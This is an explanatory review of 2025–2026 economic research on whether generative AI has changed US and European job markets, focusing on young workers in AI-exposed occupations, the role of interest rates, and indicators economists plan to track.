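The mix of jobs changed slightly faster after ChatGPT came out than in the earlier periods, but the faster change had already begun, so AI is probably not the main cause. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, meaning jobs in which it could save time on many tasks, hardly changed. People from exposed jobs did not become a larger share of the unemployed either. A 2026 review of the research for Brookings reports much the same result after three years. It also finds that the mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when many workers were leaving farms.

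As with adoption rates, the starting dates affect this comparison, because many offices already had computers by 1984. Computers also kept changing the mix of jobs for decades. The match with the early computer years is therefore evidence that AI has not yet changed the job market unusually fast, but it is a poor guide to the next ten years. The researchers also acknowledge that their method could miss small early effects, which they compare to "a small fire starting on the stove", though it would detect large ones.

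### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of AI's effect on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million employees of American firms. The August revision follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and divides them into five groups.

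Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

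The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as workers did in most jobs. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on the tasks people bring to its model Claude, which separate tasks Claude does itself from those it helps a person do. In occupations where the share of fully delegated work was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. This difference was smaller for older workers. Young workers' employment showed no such link to the use of Claude as a helper, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where that use was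 common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at supplying knowledge that can be written down and taught in a classroom than knowledge that workers gain through practice. The evidence is suggestive, but Claude itself sorts the conversations, and its users may not be typical.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results that weaken their case. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed. The gap halves to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and in a larger sample of firms it shrinks to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. The adjustment removes part of the real effect if AI replaces what people learn at university, but it is appropriate if something else has hurt graduates, such as the disruption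 of their schooling in the pandemic.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. The 19% figure therefore probably describes many white-collar employers fairly well but is too high for the whole country.

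### Why the totals look calm

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022. A little over half of them, about 4% of all workers, were in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 of these exposed young workers equals about 0.9% of all jobs, spread over three and a half years in which total employment grew by 6%. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would barely show in a national job count.

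Total employment figures also hid the losses of handloom weavers and older telephone operators. Steady totals are good evidence against the mass unemployment that some AI companies' leaders have predicted, but they give little evidence on whether particular groups are losing out.

### Interest rates and the timing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the job-posting data can check their argument. They found that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June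 2023, two months before OpenAI first released a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies.

In employment data, a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size, because younger workers keep moving into them.

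This is a good argument, because it means a fall in employment among the youngest workers is not in itself a sign of AI. But it doesn't rule AI out, since AI could be one of the reasons employers stopped hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet answer that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate, whereas AI should have affected junior jobs first.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar conclusion from unemployment benefit claims. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than others, but this advantage began to shrink early in 2022. In most of these occupations, the risk levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. Once Frank and colleagues allowed for interest rates, the release of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. Months before the release,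 people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer highly exposed jobs than earlier graduates, according to the millions of LinkedIn profiles they studied.

Benefit claims are a poor measure of the harm that the payroll records suggest, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. The LinkedIn profiles include new graduates, but the job data end in December 2024. Both sources are better evidence of how the problem began than of why it has continued.

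In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. In their August revision, the 18-point gap did not change when they allowed for this sensitivity. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much software firms and consultancies depend on cheap finance.

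In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reported that, after allowing for changes in each firm's total employment, the fall among exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later fall is harder to attribute to interest rates, because the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to come down. It is also more than a correction of the pandemic hiring boom, because employment of young people in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, had already returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it.

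Most plausibly, higher interest rates and the end of the boom explain much of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and AI has contributed since. Even the evidence for 2024 is now less solid. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say that their estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing.

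Other studies of job advertisements support the sceptics. Liberty Street Economics found little sign of a separate, AI-driven fall in American postings. A study of Swedish vacancies, described in ProMarket, found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT. It used the seven months between the central bank's first rate rise and ChatGPT's release to separate the effects of the two.

### Firms and workers who use AI

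All these studies compare occupations that AI could affect, whether or not employers in them use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers who use AI with those who don't. It links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. The survey covers eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, journalism and software development.

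Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on either. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations, as it did in America. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, so firms' use of AI does not seem to be the cause.

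That is the best evidence against AI as the cause, but it has three limits. First, about 40% of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison group had partly adopted AI too. Second, if employers hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, the fall would appear at both kinds of workplace. Third, a 2% limit does not rule out losses like those in the Dutch study of automating firms, which were small at first and grew over five years.

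Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work itself. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, such as checking AI's output, and this rose to about 17% where employers promoted it. These new tasks are an early sign of reinstatement. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Too few people changed occupation to raise average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

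In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France. Fewer workers' contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Three countries now have a similar fall among the young, and in the two with data on firms' use of AI, heavy users have not cut their total workforce more than other firms.

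### Entrants and incumbents

In the telephone case, existing workers lost out while new workers adapted. Early figures for AI show the opposite pattern, with employers keeping experienced workers and hiring fewer beginners, as English bootmakers and German manufacturers did.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because researchers have measured different things. The 11% fall among young workers in AI-exposed jobs is much smaller than the fall in young women's operator jobs after a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross also counted the other jobs that young women found, which is why they could say that entrants adapted. A similar count for AI gives a milder result than the 19%, with employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample falling by only about 2% because jobs in less exposed occupations grew. But employment in every older group grew over the same period, by as much as 11%, so the young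 have not fully made up the loss.

AI does not seem to have caused unusual unemployment among recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Graduates may be finding work in less exposed occupations, much as young women found office and restaurant jobs after the cutovers. The dashboard shows that young people's employment has fallen sharply in software development and customer service and grown among home health aides. Unemployment figures cannot show whether the new work is as good, because a computer science graduate who became an aide would count as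 employed.

Many of the young people in these figures also had little chance to adapt. A 23-year-old looking for a first job in 2024 had probably chosen a degree before ChatGPT existed. In that respect, these graduates are more like newly trained telephone operators than the girls who left school after the cutover and never learned the switchboard. Students choosing degrees now will be a fairer test of how entrants cope.

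The evidence that incumbents have been spared is firmer, but their protection may not last. Employers can cut back on hiring instead of laying off incumbents only while enough work remains for them, and so far AI has taken over parts of jobs. If it does most of the work in an occupation, experienced workers could lose their jobs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Payroll totals can also miss such losses, because the count doesn't change when a 50-year-old loses one job and takes a worse one in the same occupation.

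The early losses among young workers are also far from proof that the tragedy framing is right. Economists have not settled how much AI contributed, and nobody yet knows whether the people affected will catch up. Getting a first job a year late is a setback, but the telephone operators' losses lasted longer, with census records showing them still worse off up to ten years later. Confident forecasts can also mislead people entering the workforce. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. AI now does some of their tasks, but there is a shortage of radiologists.

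### How economists' views moved in 2026

Early in 2026, sceptics led much of the debate. Iscenko and Curto Millet called the case against AI "flawed", and the Brookings review judged claims of harm to particular groups premature. By the summer, *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), took a middle position. It found no sign of an AI effect on total employment, but said that the difficult market for new graduates "may be partly due to AI". Their unemployment rate had reached 5.6%, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The brief considers a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

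Researchers with opposing results also moved towards each other. As the gap they measured grew, Brynjolfsson and colleagues became more careful about its cause. They now present the simple 19% comparison instead of an estimate adjusted for firms, and stress that it does not measure AI's effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, who titled an earlier version of their paper "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", still find small effects, but their March version gives more weight to how AI is reorganising work. Frank and colleagues argue in their October revision that their results conflict less with the payroll figures than they seem to, because the payroll gap also began as a gradual trend and shrinks after adjusting for education. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for an effect on graduates to be detectable.

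Predictions about AI's effects still differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

Economists agree more about what to watch. Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend tracking pay and job advertisements as well as employment, using several measures of exposure to AI, and following changes in the tasks that junior workers do. They have not set thresholds, but the table shows which direction of change would suggest a break from the gradual pattern so far.

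| Indicator | Latest reading | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of occupations, Brookings | Changing about as fast as in the early computer and internet years | Clear acceleration beyond the trend that began before ChatGPT |
| Unemployment by exposure, SIEPR | Up 0.77 points since 2022 in the most exposed jobs and 0.85 in the least exposed | A much faster rise in exposed jobs |
| Young workers in exposed jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19% behind their peers | The gap spreading to workers in their thirties and forties |
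| Workers leaving exposed jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Falling | A rise, especially among experienced workers |
| Earnings and hours of AI users, Humlum and Vestergaard | No effect larger than 2% by December 2024 | Clear losses for users, or for similar workers who do not use AI |

The national indicators would show a broad change but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers need to know which firms use AI and what then happened to their workers. ADP hides its clients' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check which firms have bought AI. Humlum and Vestergaard can link firms' AI use to what happened to their workers in Denmark, but their results stop in December 2024, before companies had much experience with AI agents that carry out whole tasks.
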